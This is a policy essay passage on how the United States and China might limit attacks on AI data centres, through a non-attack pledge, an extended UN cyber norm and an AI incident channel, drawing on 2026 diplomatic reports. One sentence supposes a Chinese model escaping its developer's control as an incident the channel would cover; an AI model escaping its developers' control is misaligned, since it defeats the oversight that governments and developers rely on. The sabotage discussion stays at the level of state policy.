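### A mutual pledge not to attack AI sites

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The agreement took effect in 1991, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January, even in years of serious fighting. The United States and China could make a similar pledge about AI sites, covering both cyber and physical attacks.

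Both countries would gain something from a pledge not to attack listed sites, because both have expensive sites that are hard to defend. The pledge would also remove the awkwardness of threatening to punish acts that their own agencies might be planning. They would not have to agree on how much damage counts as an armed attack, because any deliberate attack on a listed site would break the pledge.

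The main objection is that governments would be least likely to keep the pledge when it was most needed. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would be promising to give up one of its few ways to prevent it, and could break that promise secretly. MAIM also depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. India and Pakistan had an extra reason for restraint, because damage to a reactor could spread radiation across their border. Destroying a server hall would have no comparable effect.

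In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets through computer networks for commercial gain. That precedent is also discouraging, because by 2018 American officials were saying that China was breaking the agreement. A pledge covering listed civilian data centres in peacetime would be more realistic than one covering the most advanced training sites, but it would not stop the strikes that worry governments most.

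### Extending the 2015 UN norm

The states could instead build on an existing norm. In July 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, recommended 11 voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace. Under one of them, a state should not violate its obligations under international law by conducting or knowingly supporting cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its use "to provide services to the public". The General Assembly later called on all states to follow the group's report.

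States could extend the norm to AI sites without a treaty. A later group said in 2021 that each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, so the United States could tell other governments that it counts major AI data centres as critical infrastructure. Its March 2026 strategy already comes close to doing so. A state protesting against sabotage could then cite a standard that the attacker had accepted, without claiming to have suffered an armed attack.

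However, the words about public services may not cover every data centre. One that runs hospital software provides a service to the public, but one used only to train a new model may not, and a state seeking to delay an AI project would choose the training site. The part of the norm about damage might still protect that site if the victim had designated it as critical and the attacker had damaged something, but states could easily dispute whether secretly corrupting data counts as damage. Because the norm refers to existing legal obligations, an attacker could also deny that it had broken any.

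Compliance has also been poor. Five months after the group finished its report, hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers over the attack. The norm gives victims a better basis for complaint but shows little sign of stopping a determined state.

### Crisis channels and the US-China talks

A crisis channel requires less of governments than a red line or a pledge, because neither side has to give up anything or agree on a threshold. After an unexplained failure at a data centre, the affected government could ask whether the other side was responsible. If the other government was innocent, it could quickly deny involvement and offer evidence about who else might have done it. If it was guilty, it could say privately that it planned nothing further, although it would still be confessing to the victim.

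A guilty government can also lie over such a channel, and the channel works only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Washington and Moscow set up a line for cyber incidents in 2013, and President Obama used it in 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. The warning got through clearly, but Russia had already done much of the damage.

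US and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of President Xi's state visit that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and build a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI".

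Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That would cover a Chinese model that escaped its developer's control, but not obviously an American question about whether China had sabotaged a data centre. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

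The choice of officials matters because people who negotiate tariffs do not command cyber forces. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the earlier Geneva meeting in May 2024 as a mismatch, since the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the two sides also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. That agreement may be more useful after a cyber strike.

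Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said in a speech that the meeting would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the meeting, Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his call with Trump's opposition to global rules.

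The most specific result reported was an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed to this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement might keep a machine from ordering retaliation, but a person could still misread a limited strike, and covert sabotage of a training run might not count as a major operation.

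It is not publicly clear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November, or whether the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. For the channel to help after a limited strike, they will have to agree that either side can use it to ask about damage to its own AI sites, and staff it with people who can find out the answer.
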